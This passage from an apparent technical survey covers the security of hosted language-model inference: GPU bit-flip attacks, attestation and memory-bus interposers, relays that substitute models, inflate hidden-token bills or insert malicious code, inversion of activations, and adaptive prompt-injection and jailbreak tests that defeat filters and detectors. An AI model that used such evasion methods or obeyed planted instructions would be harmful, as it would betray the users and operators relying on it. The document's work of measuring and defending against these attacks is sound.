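| HBM2 and HBM2e | None | A30, A100 | Built into the memory chips of the A100 |
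| GDDR7 | None | Newer cards tested by the April teams | Built into the memory chips |
| HBM3 | Not tested in GPUThor | Not tested in GPUThor | Built into the memory chips |

Schneier's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* attributes the RTX 3060 result to GeForge. According to Tom's Hardware, the April researchers found bit flips in most of the 25 GDDR6 cards they tested and in none of the cards with GDDR6X or GDDR7. The large data-centre GPUs that serve most commercial models use HBM, so they look much safer at present. But a card that resists known attacks may still be vulnerable to a better one, as GPUThor showed. Built-in error correction hides single bit flips and doesn't reliably stop triple ones.

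According to OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing resources for research, Nvidia now recommends that operators keep ECC on, use data-centre cards for sensitive work, and watch for unexplained memory errors and GPU resets. It also recommends turning on the IOMMU, which limits the areas of main memory a device can reach. The IOMMU blocks only some routes from the GPU to the host. GPUBreach got past it by exploiting bugs in Nvidia's driver, and Lin and colleagues also gained control with the IOMMU on, using a triple flip that ECC failed to report.

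All these attacks require the attacker to run their own program on the GPU. An employee who types questions into the help desk can't do that, so a server that runs only the company's own model is at little risk. The risk is greatest where customers rent time on the same GPU. Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU mode gives each customer separate memory channels, which prevents one customer's program from flipping bits in another's data.

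### How a trusted execution environment earns a customer's trust

A trusted execution environment, unlike the defences described so far, is designed to protect data even if the operator is dishonest. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts everything it writes to main memory, using a key that never leaves the chip. A confidential GPU blocks the host from reading its memory and exchanges only encrypted data with the confidential virtual machine.

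Attestation, which lets the customer check this remotely, works roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key in each chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. As the machine starts, the hardware computes a hash of the firmware and software it loads. This hash is called a measurement.
3. The customer's software sends a new random number, so that nobody can answer with an old report.
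4. The protected program creates an encryption key pair and keeps the private half. The hardware signs a report containing the measurement, the random number and the public half.
5. The customer's software checks the certificate and the signature, and compares the measurement with a list of approved versions.
6. If everything matches, it encrypts the prompt with the public key from the report and sends it.

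The report can be written as

report = Sign(chip's key; measurement, random number, public encryption key)

The report has to include the encryption key, because otherwise a dishonest operator could pass on a genuine report from a protected machine while reading the prompts on an unprotected one. With a confidential GPU, the customer has to check separate reports for the GPU and the processor.

Attestation can also fail when nobody has tampered with the GPU. Nvidia describes a repair that permanently disables a faulty memory channel on some of its Hopper GPUs. The repair changes the measurements, so attestation can fail with certain older drivers. Updating the driver is a better fix than switching off the check, which would remove the protection.

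Apple uses the same principle for its assistant. *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Apple Intelligence runs models on the device when it can and sends heavier requests to a private cloud. This service, Private Cloud Compute, runs on Apple's own chips. The phone encrypts a request only for servers running software listed in a public log, and researchers can inspect that software. Apple designed the servers to delete the request after answering, and gave its staff no general way to log in. It also routes requests through an outside relay, which makes it hard to steer a particular person's requests to a compromised server.

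Users of Apple's service still have to trust Apple's hardware, but anyone can check whether Apple has published the software that the service runs. If a provider does not publish its software, customers have to trust its claim that the attested program protects their prompts.

Confidential computing slows GPUs only a little. Shi and colleagues' version of GIFT for confidential hardware reduced throughput by up to 7%, including the overhead of GIFT's own tracking. The loss rose to as much as 10.7% with speculative decoding, largely because it sends more encrypted traffic between the CPU and the GPU. Calculations inside the GPU run at about their normal speed, so a large model that spends a long time computing on each piece of data should slow down less.

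The larger obstacle is that customers can't get this protection unless the provider offers it. Of the 50 defences that Zhou and colleagues reviewed, none of the hardware or cryptographic ones that protect against the provider could be adopted by a customer alone. The help-desk company can choose a provider that offers attestation, or rent a confidential machine and run an open-weight model on it, but it can't add attestation to an ordinary API.

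### Attacks on the memory bus

In autumn 2025, three attacks showed that someone with physical access to a server can defeat these protections cheaply. Each used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. They targeted Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, the processor features that most confidential cloud machines rely on.

| Attack | Memory | Protection defeated | Reported equipment cost | Outcome |
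|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | SGX, SEV-SNP | About $50 | Access to protected SGX memory; false attestation on AMD |
| WireTap | DDR4 | SGX | Under $1,000 | Theft of an attestation key |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Theft of attestation keys; false assurance about confidential GPUs |

The weakness they share is a compromise that the manufacturers made for speed. Server processors encrypt memory so that the same value P at the same address a always produces the same ciphertext:

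C = E(key, a, P)

An observer on the memory bus can therefore tell when a value recurs, and the hardware doesn't check whether someone has replaced new ciphertext with old. Intel's earlier desktop version of SGX did check, but only for a small area of memory. Extending that check to hundreds of gigabytes would slow a server considerably.

TEE.fail, developed by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, matters most for AI services because it works on current DDR5 servers. An attacker who opens one server can steal a key and use it to sign reports claiming that any software they like is running in a protected environment. Until the manufacturer revokes that key, the attacker can also produce false reports for work done on other machines. The attack undermines Nvidia's confidential GPUs too, although it doesn't break into the GPU's memory. A customer's checks could succeed while the model was running with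 no protection.

Intel and AMD responded that their products are not designed to prevent physical attacks of this kind, and AMD said it planned no fix. This matches their documentation, and few buyers would accept much slower memory to stop an attack that requires opening the server. But vendors and cloud companies often promote confidential computing as a way to avoid trusting the operator, and the operator controls physical access to the servers. In practice, the hardware protects against other tenants, remote intruders and administrators who work through software, but not against an operator, repair technician or supplier who can fit an interposer without being caught.

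Guards, cameras and maintenance records make a physical attack risky for a large cloud company, and being caught would be very expensive. These safeguards offer much less protection on a marketplace where anonymous hosts rent out their own servers, because the host has unlimited time alone with the machine and may profit from reading customers' data. An attestation report signed by genuine hardware doesn't show where that hardware is.

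Changing the memory encryption requires new processors, so servers already in use will keep the weakness. Operators can control who handles the machines, seal the cases and inspect them after repairs. Apple says it photographs the components of its Private Cloud Compute servers in detail before sealing the servers, and fits each server with a tamper switch. A customer who rents a confidential machine for sensitive work should ask for comparable evidence, and for a way to confirm that the chip named in the attestation report belongs to a server in the provider's data centre.

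## When the party running the model is the attacker

A customer who rents a model gets back an answer, a model name and a token count, all from the party that ran the model. Zhou and colleagues give two conditions for service integrity. The distribution of answers must stay within an agreed distance of the contracted model's, and the charge must match the tokens actually used.

A customer cannot tell from a single answer whether the provider ran the promised model or charged the right amount. In November 2026, Wu and colleagues reported putting the same test questions to official APIs and to relays. The official Claude Opus 5 answered 99.2% correctly, and one relay that claimed to sell the same model answered 70.4%. Because the official model was only 1.4 times as likely to get any one question right, a single right answer is weak evidence that the relay is running it. The difference is clear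 over 125 answers, with 124 right from the official model and 88 from the relay. The charge is harder to check, because the customer can count the tokens in the visible answer but not those in the hidden reasoning.

### Different models under the same name

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, described a test that customers can run without the provider's help. The customer sends the same prompts many times to the API and to a trusted copy of the model. The similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same character. The test then calculates

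distance = (average similarity within the copy's answers) + (average similarity within the API's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets)

The distance is close to zero if both sets come from the same distribution. The customer can estimate how large a distance chance alone would produce by repeatedly shuffling the answers between the two sets and recalculating the distance. In simulations with ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for quantised and watermarked models.

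Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints (each one model at one company) in summer 2024, for less than a dollar per check. The endpoints came from nine companies selling access to four of Meta's Llama models, and 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Fewer than one would be expected to differ by chance. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

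Those models are now obsolete, and later audits have focused on resellers of closed models. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", which bypass regional restrictions and don't disclose where they send requests. They found 17 such services used in 187 research papers. They used the fingerprinting tool LLMmap to test eight models at each of three services, and 11 of the 24 endpoints failed. In a trial with known models, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of genuine endpoints, so false alarms should account for about one failure at most.

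Only some of these failures look like fraud. At two services, the model sold as "GPT-5" most closely matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model that costs far less to run. But in four cases the closest match was a larger or newer model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini, which fraud would not easily explain. The tool identified Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly at all three services, yet the model's accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% there, compared with 83.8% on the official API. Changed settings or truncated answers might cause that gap without any substitution. Zhang and colleagues treat a fingerprint match as support for a claim of substitution, not as proof.

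A gateway can also serve the right model but discard part of the conversation to save on input tokens. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, tested for this with a 25-turn conversation. They told the model a preference, changed the subject, updated the preference, changed the subject again and then asked what the preference was. Across ten commercial gateways, they found cases of lost memory, silent model substitution and charges that differed from the announced prices.

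The most recent evidence is Wu and colleagues' audit of 20 relays selling Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra. Seven of the ten cheap relays, and two of the ten that charged the official price or more, gave answers for at least one model that differed measurably from the official ones. The sample wasn't random, and a gap this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if price made no difference, so a high price is weak reassurance at best.

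Testing a relay once isn't enough either. When the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, six relays differed from the official service both times, but others had changed. One that charged the official price had matched GPT-6 Astra in the first round and scored 25 percentage points lower in the second. Some of its answers incorrectly described events of 2025 and early 2026 as not having happened yet, while other answers to the same questions were right. This is consistent with the relay sending part of its traffic to an older model.

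Partial substitution is hard to detect, especially when the substitute is closely related to the model it replaces. Wu and colleagues mixed real answers from GPT-6 Astra with answers from cheaper models and counted how often their test detected the substitution.

| Share of Astra's answers replaced | Detected when the substitute was Claude Haiku 4.5 | Detected when it was GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
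| 10% | 47.1% | 0% |
| 25% | 100% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 100% | 77.7% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

These rates are probably optimistic, because the researchers had chosen questions that the cheaper models tended to get wrong.

### Honest reasons for a difference

Two unaltered copies of a model can give different answers to the same prompt, even with deliberate randomness turned off. Chips add long lists of numbers in an order that can depend on the batch and the hardware, and rounding makes the total depend slightly on that order. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one the model picks, and with it the rest of the answer. The tolerance in the first condition allows for such noise. Gao and colleagues similarly accepted an endpoint if it matched the original weights at either 32-bit or 16-bit precision.

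Coarser quantisation is a business decision that makes a model cheaper to run but can noticeably change its answers. Whether it breaches the contract depends on what the provider has disclosed. Only two of the nine companies in the 2024 audit disclosed any optimisation that would alter the model's answers.

Added instructions can have an even larger effect. In an early pilot, Opus 5's score rose from 6 to 20 out of 40 after Wu and colleagues removed an instruction about refusing. One relay in their main audit wrapped requests in the instructions of a coding assistant, which might explain its lower score. Through another relay, Opus 5 refused 29 of 135 harmless questions, whereas the official API refused one. That relay's other answers were as good as the official API's. A customer who finds a difference should therefore ask the relay about wrappers and settings before accusing it of selling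 a fake model.

### Relays that alter the answer

An altered answer can do more harm than one from a weaker model, because a coding agent may execute it with the developer's permissions. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 paid relays and 400 free ones. One paid relay and eight free ones inserted malicious code into responses. Seventeen relays touched Amazon cloud credentials planted as bait, and one stole cryptocurrency using a planted key.

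Wu and colleagues found no malicious insertions in 3,332 responses to coding and set-up questions. This is compatible with the larger study, in which 2% of relays inserted code, because at that rate a random sample of 20 relays would contain none that do so about two times in three. Wu and colleagues also chose relays that publish prices and accept cards or PayPal, and they sent isolated questions with no credentials to steal. Liu and colleagues found two relays that used triggers to evade detection, so a short test with harmless questions could miss an attack.

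Four relays in Wu and colleagues' first round returned tool calls after the client had switched tools off. The calls named a dummy tool, 24 of them came from one relay, and none appeared in the second round, so a fault in converting formats is as plausible as an attack. In either case, the application should check every tool call against its own list of permitted actions and reject any that are not on it.

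An honest relay may also pass requests to a dishonest one. Liu and colleagues set up weakly secured decoys to see who would use them. The decoys handled two billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials in 440 sessions of OpenAI's coding agent Codex. In 401 of those sessions, the agent could already act without asking for approval.

A provider could sign each answer, its tool calls and its token counts so that the customer's software can detect tampering. Liu and colleagues report that no provider enforces such a check. Signatures would expose tampering by relays, but a provider could still sign a false token count.

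### Bills for hidden reasoning

Suppose an answer has 500 visible tokens and 5,000 hidden reasoning tokens. The provider charges $5 per million output tokens and reports 20% more hidden tokens than the model generated.

| | Honest count | Honest charge | Inflated count | Inflated charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible answer | 500 | $0.0025 | 500 | $0.0025 |
| Hidden reasoning | 5,000 | $0.0250 | 6,000 | $0.0300 |
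| Total output | 5,500 | $0.0275 | 6,500 | $0.0325 |

The customer loses half a cent per answer. If the help desk's 300 employees each ask ten such questions a day, it loses $15 a day, or $3,750 over 250 working days. Nobody is likely to notice, because the amount of reasoning varies from question to question by far more than 20%.

The proportions in this example are realistic. In *CoIn*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that hidden tokens often outnumbered visible ones by at least ten to one. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) adds that an agent service could inflate the number of hidden model or tool calls in the same way.

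CoIn lets an auditor check the number of hidden reasoning tokens without reading the reasoning. The provider makes a fingerprint of each token, hashes the fingerprints in pairs, and keeps hashing the results in pairs until one hash is left. Giving this final hash to the auditor commits the provider to the whole list. The auditor then picks tokens at random and asks for their fingerprints and the hashes needed to recalculate the final one. For a list of 5,000 tokens, each sampled token requires 13 hashes. Since a provider could fill the list with rubbish, CoIn also scores how relevant the sampled text seems to the answer.

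In Sun and colleagues' own tests, CoIn detected up to 94.7% of inflated counts, but only 40.1% when a tenth of the tokens were fake. It did much worse against providers that adapt to the audit. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed that such a provider could inflate the count by up to 1,469% on average without being caught, which would turn a $100 reasoning bill into one of about $1,569.

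Hoque and colleagues also defeated two other audits. The first, PALACE, estimates the amount of hidden reasoning from the prompt and the answer. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) presents it as a check that users can run themselves, but its auditor learns partly from data that the provider supplies. Hoque and colleagues raised its estimates by 247% by corrupting that data. The second audit assumes that the customer can read all the reasoning. Even then, the same text can be split into tokens in several ways, so a provider could overcharge by 50.85% without detection.

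All three audits rely on evidence from the party under suspicion. Hoque and colleagues made CoIn harder to fool by choosing its scoring model only after the provider had committed to a list. At most 28% of fabricated reasoning blocks then passed, down from 73%. A counter inside trusted hardware would be enough to verify the token count for visible text. For hidden reasoning, the hardware would also have to confirm that the model generated the tokens, because a provider could otherwise feed the counter padding.

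These experiments show what a dishonest provider could do, but none detected a real provider overcharging. The nearest evidence from the market concerns input tokens. Five of the relays that Wu and colleagues tested reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API for identical requests. One counted 4,418 tokens, 4,224 of them cached, for a question that the official API counted as 36, and its customers' balances fell accordingly. At $1 per million input tokens and $0.10 per million cached ones, the input for a million such questions would cost about $616 instead of $36. The relay may have added a long system prompt or invented the tokens, but the customer can't tell which and pays either way.

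### Turning a model's numbers back into text

A relay or provider can store every prompt while giving perfect answers, and no outside test would reveal this. Some designs therefore give the operator only numbers that the model computed from the text. These numbers are much less private than they look, because they must retain nearly all the information in the text for the model to work.

An embedding represents a whole passage as one list of numbers. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes how an earlier method, Vec2Text, recovers the passage from its embedding. A trained model guesses the passage, then repeatedly embeds the guess, compares the result with the target embedding and corrects the guess.

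Activations give away more, because each layer produces a separate list for every token. The list at position t depends only on the tokens up to that point:

hₜ = F(x₁ … xₜ)

Someone who has the weights of the layers in F can therefore recover the prompt one token at a time, from left to right. At each position, they try tokens from the vocabulary until one produces the activations they observed, then move on to the next. With a vocabulary of 32,000 and a prompt of 100 tokens, this takes at most 3.2 million trials, whereas there are about 10⁴⁵⁰ possible prompts. The method works only if different prompts produce different activations, and *What Does the Server See?* (2026) cites a proof that they almost always do.

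A stored KV cache carries much the same information as the activations, since the engine calculates keys and values by multiplying those activations by fixed matrices. A company that moves its caches to outside storage should protect them as carefully as the prompts. KV-Cloak, one of the defences in Zhou and colleagues' review, uses secret matrices to scramble the cache in a way the engine can reverse, but only the party running the engine can install it.

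### Inference split among several parties

People who can't fit a large model on one machine sometimes divide its layers among several. The first machine turns the prompt into activations and sends them to the next, and the last one produces the output. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) reports that several companies are building platforms that do this. Normally only the first machine receives the prompt as text, which can give users a false sense of privacy.

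*Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) measured how much of the user's text a cloud server could recover when the user's own computer ran the first few layers. A simple decoder, trained on examples of activations and their tokens, identified about 59% of tokens when two layers ran locally, 44% with four and 35% with eight. The test had only 221 samples, and results varied by about ten percentage points between runs, so the trend is more reliable than the exact figures.

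Running more layers locally helps against that decoder, but if the model is public, an attacker can download the weights and use the left-to-right search, which in principle recovers the exact text at any depth. Keeping the first layers secret would block this search, but an attacker could probably approximate them if they are only a lightly fine-tuned version of a public model's layers.

A dishonest participant can also manipulate the text that the model generates by altering the activations before passing them on, as *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (2025) points out. The next machine receives thousands of numbers with no obvious sign of tampering. A participant could also save money by skipping layers or running a more heavily quantised copy. Giving the same work to two unrelated participants and comparing their activations, allowing for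 rounding, would catch much of this but double the cost.

### What each remedy proves, and who has to help

| Remedy | What it offers | Reported cost | Who must cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Statistical evidence that outputs differ from a reference | Under $1 per audit in 2024 | Nobody, if the customer has the weights or an official API |
| Activation commitments (TOPLOC) | Detects a change of model, prompt or precision | Someone must rerun the model to check | The provider, and a verifier who has the weights |
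| Token-count proofs (CoIn) | Checks the count and plausibility of hidden reasoning | Up to 40% of embeddings shown to the auditor | The provider and a trusted auditor |
| Zero-knowledge proofs (zkLLM) | Proof that the committed model produced the output | Up to 15 minutes per proof, for models of up to 13 billion parameters | The provider |
| Multi-party computation (PUMA) | No single server can read the prompt | About five minutes per token for a model of seven billion parameters | Three servers that don't collude |
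| Text sanitisation | Hides selected words from the provider | Less useful answers | Nobody |

With TOPLOC, the provider records short hashes of the activations as it generates an answer. Unlike ordinary hashes, these stay similar when the activations differ only by rounding. Checking them requires the model's weights, so TOPLOC suits split inference particularly well, since participants usually run open models and any of them can act as verifier. The customer of a closed model doesn't have the weights and would have to trust an outside auditor.

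A zero-knowledge proof avoids that problem because it convinces the customer without revealing the weights. But the provider still reads the prompt, and a 15-minute wait for the proof is too long for most people asking about a VPN.

Multi-party computation hides the prompt by splitting every number into random-looking shares. For example, three servers could represent the number 7 by holding 12, −9 and 4, which add up to 7, though real systems use much larger numbers. Each server can add its own shares alone, but multiplying two hidden numbers requires the servers to exchange messages, and a language model performs billions of multiplications per token. PUMA, from 2023, was the first such system to run a model with seven billion parameters. At its speed, a 500-token answer would take nearly 42 hours, and adding 5,000 reasoning tokens would bring the total to about 19 days. PUMA also assumes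 that every server follows the protocol, so it doesn't protect against one that falsifies its share.

Progress since then has been slow. Zhou and colleagues, who searched the literature up to June 2026, reviewed eight cryptographic systems for private inference and found demonstrations on models of that size for only two, PUMA and BumbleBee. They report latency orders of magnitude higher than that of ordinary inference.

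Most customers can therefore protect a prompt only before it leaves their own computers. The help desk could replace names and account numbers with placeholders and restore them when the answer comes back. InferDPT, a more elaborate scheme, alters many words at random and uses a small local model to repair the answer. Zhou and colleagues caution that such methods protect identifiers better than meaning. If a manager asks how to dismiss an employee on sick leave, the provider still learns what the company is planning, even if the employee's name is removed. A company that needs to hide the substance of its questions has to run the model itself or find a provider that offers attested trusted hardware.

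## Which defences fit which attacks and settings

Most defences stop only one or two kinds of attack, and many of the strongest are available only to whoever runs the model. The table gives the defence with the best evidence for each class of attack. "Own server" means a self-hosted server, and "split" means inference divided among several parties.

The last column gives the kind of guarantee. A structural guarantee follows from the system's design, so it holds even when an attacker fools the model. A hardware guarantee depends on a chip working as intended, and a cryptographic guarantee depends on a calculation being too hard for anyone to do in practice. A statistical guarantee limits or measures a probability. "Empirical" means only that the attacks people have tried so far have mostly failed.

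| Attack | Settings | Defence with the best evidence | Who can deploy it | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | All | Classifier that reads the whole exchange | Whoever runs the model | Empirical |
| Altered images, sounds and signs | API, application, device | Cross-checks with other sensors or records | Developer or manufacturer | Empirical |
| Planted instructions | Application, wherever the model runs | Planning without untrusted text (CaMeL), or fixed rules for tool calls | Developer | Structural |
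| Planted false facts | Application | Control over who can add text; a separate answer from each passage (RobustRAG) | Developer | Structural, if few passages are false |
| Copying a model by training on its answers | API, relay | Hidden reasoning, and action against linked accounts | Provider | Empirical |
| Calculations from token probabilities | API | Withholding log-probabilities | Provider | Structural |
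| Recovery of fine-tuning data | All | Differential privacy during training | Whoever trains the model | Statistical |
| Timing of a shared prefix cache | API, relay, own server | Separate cache or salt for each customer | Whoever runs the engine | Structural |
| Harmful answers planted in a semantic cache | API, application, own server | Comparison with the start of a fresh answer (LaCache) | Whoever runs the cache | Empirical |
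| Eavesdropping on encrypted answers | All that stream over a network | Traffic shaping (NetShaper) | Whoever runs the server that feeds the user | Statistical |
| Wasted computation and inflated costs | All | Limits on each expensive stage, and a budget checked before each call | Developer and server operator | Structural |
| Flaws in serving software | Relay, own server | Private network, login and quick patching | Server operator | Empirical |
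| Code hidden in model files | Own server, device | Formats that store only numbers (safetensors) | Whoever loads the file | Structural |
| Altered templates and hidden behaviour | Own server, device | Comparison with the original, and tests of the exact file | Whoever loads the file | Empirical |
| Bit flips caused by another program on the GPU | Own server on rented hardware | Separate memory channels, or a GPU with one customer | Cloud provider, or a customer who rents the whole GPU | Hardware |
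| Theft of a model from a device | Device | Keeping the private part on a server | Developer | Structural |
| An operator who reads prompts | API, relay, split | Attested trusted hardware | Provider | Hardware |
| Model substitution | API, relay | Model equality testing | Customer | Statistical |
| Inflated counts of hidden tokens | API, relay | Token commitments (CoIn), weak against a provider that adapts | Provider and auditor | Statistical |
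| Tampered tool calls | Relay | List of permitted actions | Developer | Structural, for actions not on the list |
| Falsified intermediate values | Split | Activation commitments (TOPLOC) | Participants and a verifier | Statistical |

A defence can provide a structural guarantee when it doesn't have to interpret the text. For example, an engine can stop after 4,000 tokens, and an application can refuse to send mail to an unlisted address. A jailbreak classifier can't provide this kind of guarantee because it has to classify text by its meaning, such as whether a chemistry question is dangerous, and attackers can keep looking for a wording that it misclassifies.

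No cryptographic defence has the best evidence in any row. Multi-party computation would hide prompts from the operator without relying on a chip maker, but it is far too slow for a help desk.

Customers can do more to protect their own applications than to protect themselves from their provider. Zhou and colleagues found that customers could install 20 of the 50 defences they reviewed without the provider's help, including all five with structural guarantees, such as CaMeL, Progent and RobustRAG. But customers could install only six of the 20 defences aimed at a dishonest or curious provider. Five of those six alter the prompt before sending it, and the sixth is model equality testing. For the other 14, customers have to rely on their choice of provider and the contract they negotiate.

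### One application through a relay and on its own server

Zhou and colleagues give an example of four attacks on one application. The application retrieves web pages and reaches a commercial model through an intermediary, much as the company's help desk does when it uses a relay.

| Attack | Defence needed | Through a relay | On the company's own server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A page or ticket contains instructions for the agent | Rules for tool calls, or a planner that never reads the page | The company installs it | The company installs it |
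| The agent sends private text to the attacker | A fixed list of outgoing addresses | The company installs it | The company installs it |
| Another customer times the cache | Separate caches | The relay or provider must supply it | The company gives each department a salt |
| The relay substitutes a cheaper model or overcounts tokens | Tests against the official API, and a check of the bill | The company can test the model but not count the hidden tokens | Not needed, though the company should check the model file |

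If the relay allows it, the company could use its own provider key, which would give it a separate cache. The provider would also bill the company directly, so the company could check the relay against the provider's records. If the help desk sent 3,000 requests and the provider recorded 2,400, the relay must have answered the other 600 another way. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a fallback model that the company had accepted, but the company can ask. The key should have a spending limit, because the relay could misuse it.

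With all four defences in place, the relay can still keep every prompt and change the text of an answer, for example by putting a malicious download link in the VPN instructions. More filters won't do much about the relay, so a company that can't accept these risks should stop using one. False statements on retrieved pages can also still reach employees.

If the company runs the model on its own server, it avoids the risks from the relay and the provider but has to handle patching, network security, file checks and jailbreak filtering itself.

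An open-weight model may also be easier to manipulate. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) tested seven models against planted instructions in 100 scenarios, with up to 320 attempts at each. Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attempt in 66 scenarios. The open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash each did so in only one. Google was testing its own model, and its older Gemini 3.6 Flash did as badly as the open-weight ones. Still, a company that switches from a leading commercial model to an open-weight one should assume that planted instructions will often work, and rely more heavily on the first two defences in the table.

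### How far to trust a test

Many defences looked effective because their developers tested them only on a fixed list of known attacks. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows how the defence works and changes the attack after each failure. Two re-tests in 2025 found that the defences they examined did much worse against adaptive attacks.

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, re-tested eight defences on two small agents. Without any defence, ordinary attacks succeeded 56% of the time against an agent using Vicuna-7B and 9% against one using Llama3-8B. The most effective defence cut the rate for the Vicuna agent to 12%. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against every defence on both agents. One detector flagged 61% of the original attacks, but only 1% of the adapted ones on the Vicuna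 agent and 10% on the Llama agent.

These attackers had full access to the weights of the agent and the defence, which an outsider attacking a commercial service wouldn't have. The models were also small, and the test had only 100 cases. The result is better treated as a reason for caution about the earlier tests than as an estimate of how often such attacks succeed in practice.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and planted instructions. Most had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero, but on re-test the rate was above 90% for most of them. For Meta SecAlign, which trains a model to ignore planted commands, it rose from 2% to 96%. PIGuard did better than the other filters but still let 71% of attacks succeed. MELON, which runs a hidden second check, failed 76% of the time against an attacker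 who knew nothing about it and 95% against one who knew its design, so secrecy gave little protection.

People were even better at breaking the defences than the automated methods were. On a selected set of scenarios, an automated search succeeded in 69%, while participants in a contest with more than 500 entrants collectively succeeded in all of them. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how expensive it was to break, so they set no tight limit on computing power. A defence that costs an attacker thousands of dollars to defeat may still be worth having, and they accept that filters can stop unsophisticated attacks.

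A fair test gives the attacker full knowledge of the defence, uses both human and automated attacks, and reports how many attempts and how much computation they took. Someone should also check the successes by hand, because an attack can fool an automated judge as well as the model. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) gives its attacker the defence's prompts and decision rules but not its weights, and allows up to ten rounds to improve each attack. Because the paper reports these limits, readers can see that a defence that survived its test might not survive 300 rounds.

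The number of attempts matters a great deal. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

In a coding test, single attack attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's late-2025 model, succeeded 4.7% of the time. From that rate, the formula predicts a 38% chance of at least one success within ten attempts and 99% within a hundred. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) gives the measured rates as 33.6% and 63.0%. Some scenarios were evidently much harder to attack than others. A buyer should ask for results at several numbers of attempts, because the formula can't reliably predict them from the single-attempt rate.

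### What later tests found

Defences that work outside the model have done better in adaptive tests, though the evidence is still limited. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which applies fixed rules to tool calls, on a small open-weight model. Progent cut the average success rate of ordinary attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. An adaptive attack that targeted Progent's use of a language model to write the rules did no better, with a success rate of 2.6%.

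The adaptive attack succeeded less often than the ordinary one, which suggests that it was weak, as Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge. They didn't try an attack that uses only permitted actions, which is the most obvious way around such rules. They also work for a company that sells agent security. With the defence in place, the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the number of model calls per task rose about fifteenfold.

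*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar contrast. An automated attacker tried to extract secrets from nine configurations over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in the application's code, which checked each answer before the user received it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter is easy to write for a known password, but would be much harder to write for a confidential plan that the model could describe in many different words.

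*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that several detectors using unrelated signals should be harder to evade than one stronger detector. This is plausible only if the detectors make different mistakes. Two independent filters that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1%, so an attacker would need about 100 tries on average to get past both. If both miss the same attacks, the second adds little. Nasr and colleagues got past every detector they tried, including several used together.

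Testing practice is improving. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports tests of its own defence against six adaptive attacks, though with only ten cases from each group of tasks.

Results can also go out of date when attackers get better models. In Kurakin and colleagues' tests, Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack that three weaker Gemini models devised within 150 attempts, but it resisted in only 87% of scenarios when the attacker was another copy of Gemini 4 Argon. By comparison, recent Gemini models fail less than 1% of the time on attacks carried over from the Gray Swan competition.

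Kurakin and colleagues' scenarios may exaggerate the danger because the planted instructions asked for harmless actions unrelated to the user's task, and a model might be more suspicious of a request to steal data. The researchers also switched off Google's defences outside the model. With those defences on, a different version of the attack succeeded within 25 attempts in 6 of 80 scenarios against the older Gemini 3.6 Flash.

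### When one defence undermines another

A guarantee for one component may not hold for the whole system. Suppose a provider uses differential privacy to fine-tune a model, so that nobody can tell much about whether a particular ticket was in the training data. It then adds a filter that blocks any answer matching a training ticket. An attacker can ask the model to repeat a suspected ticket and see whether the filter steps in. If the filter always blocks tickets from the training data and never blocks others, differential privacy would require

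1 ≤ e^ε × 0 + δ

No value of ε can satisfy this, because δ is close to zero. The model's guarantee still holds, but the filter uses the training data directly and reveals information that the training was designed to protect. Zhou and colleagues cite work showing such leaks from output filters and from removing duplicates before training. A provider can reduce the problem by filtering against a list that doesn't depend on the private data, such as general patterns for passwords and account numbers.

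Trusted hardware and shared caches can conflict in a similar way. If the attested software shares its prefix cache between customers, another customer can still time the cache. The attestation would be accurate, since the software is doing what its developers intended. A customer who buys confidential computing should therefore ask whether the attested configuration separates caches.

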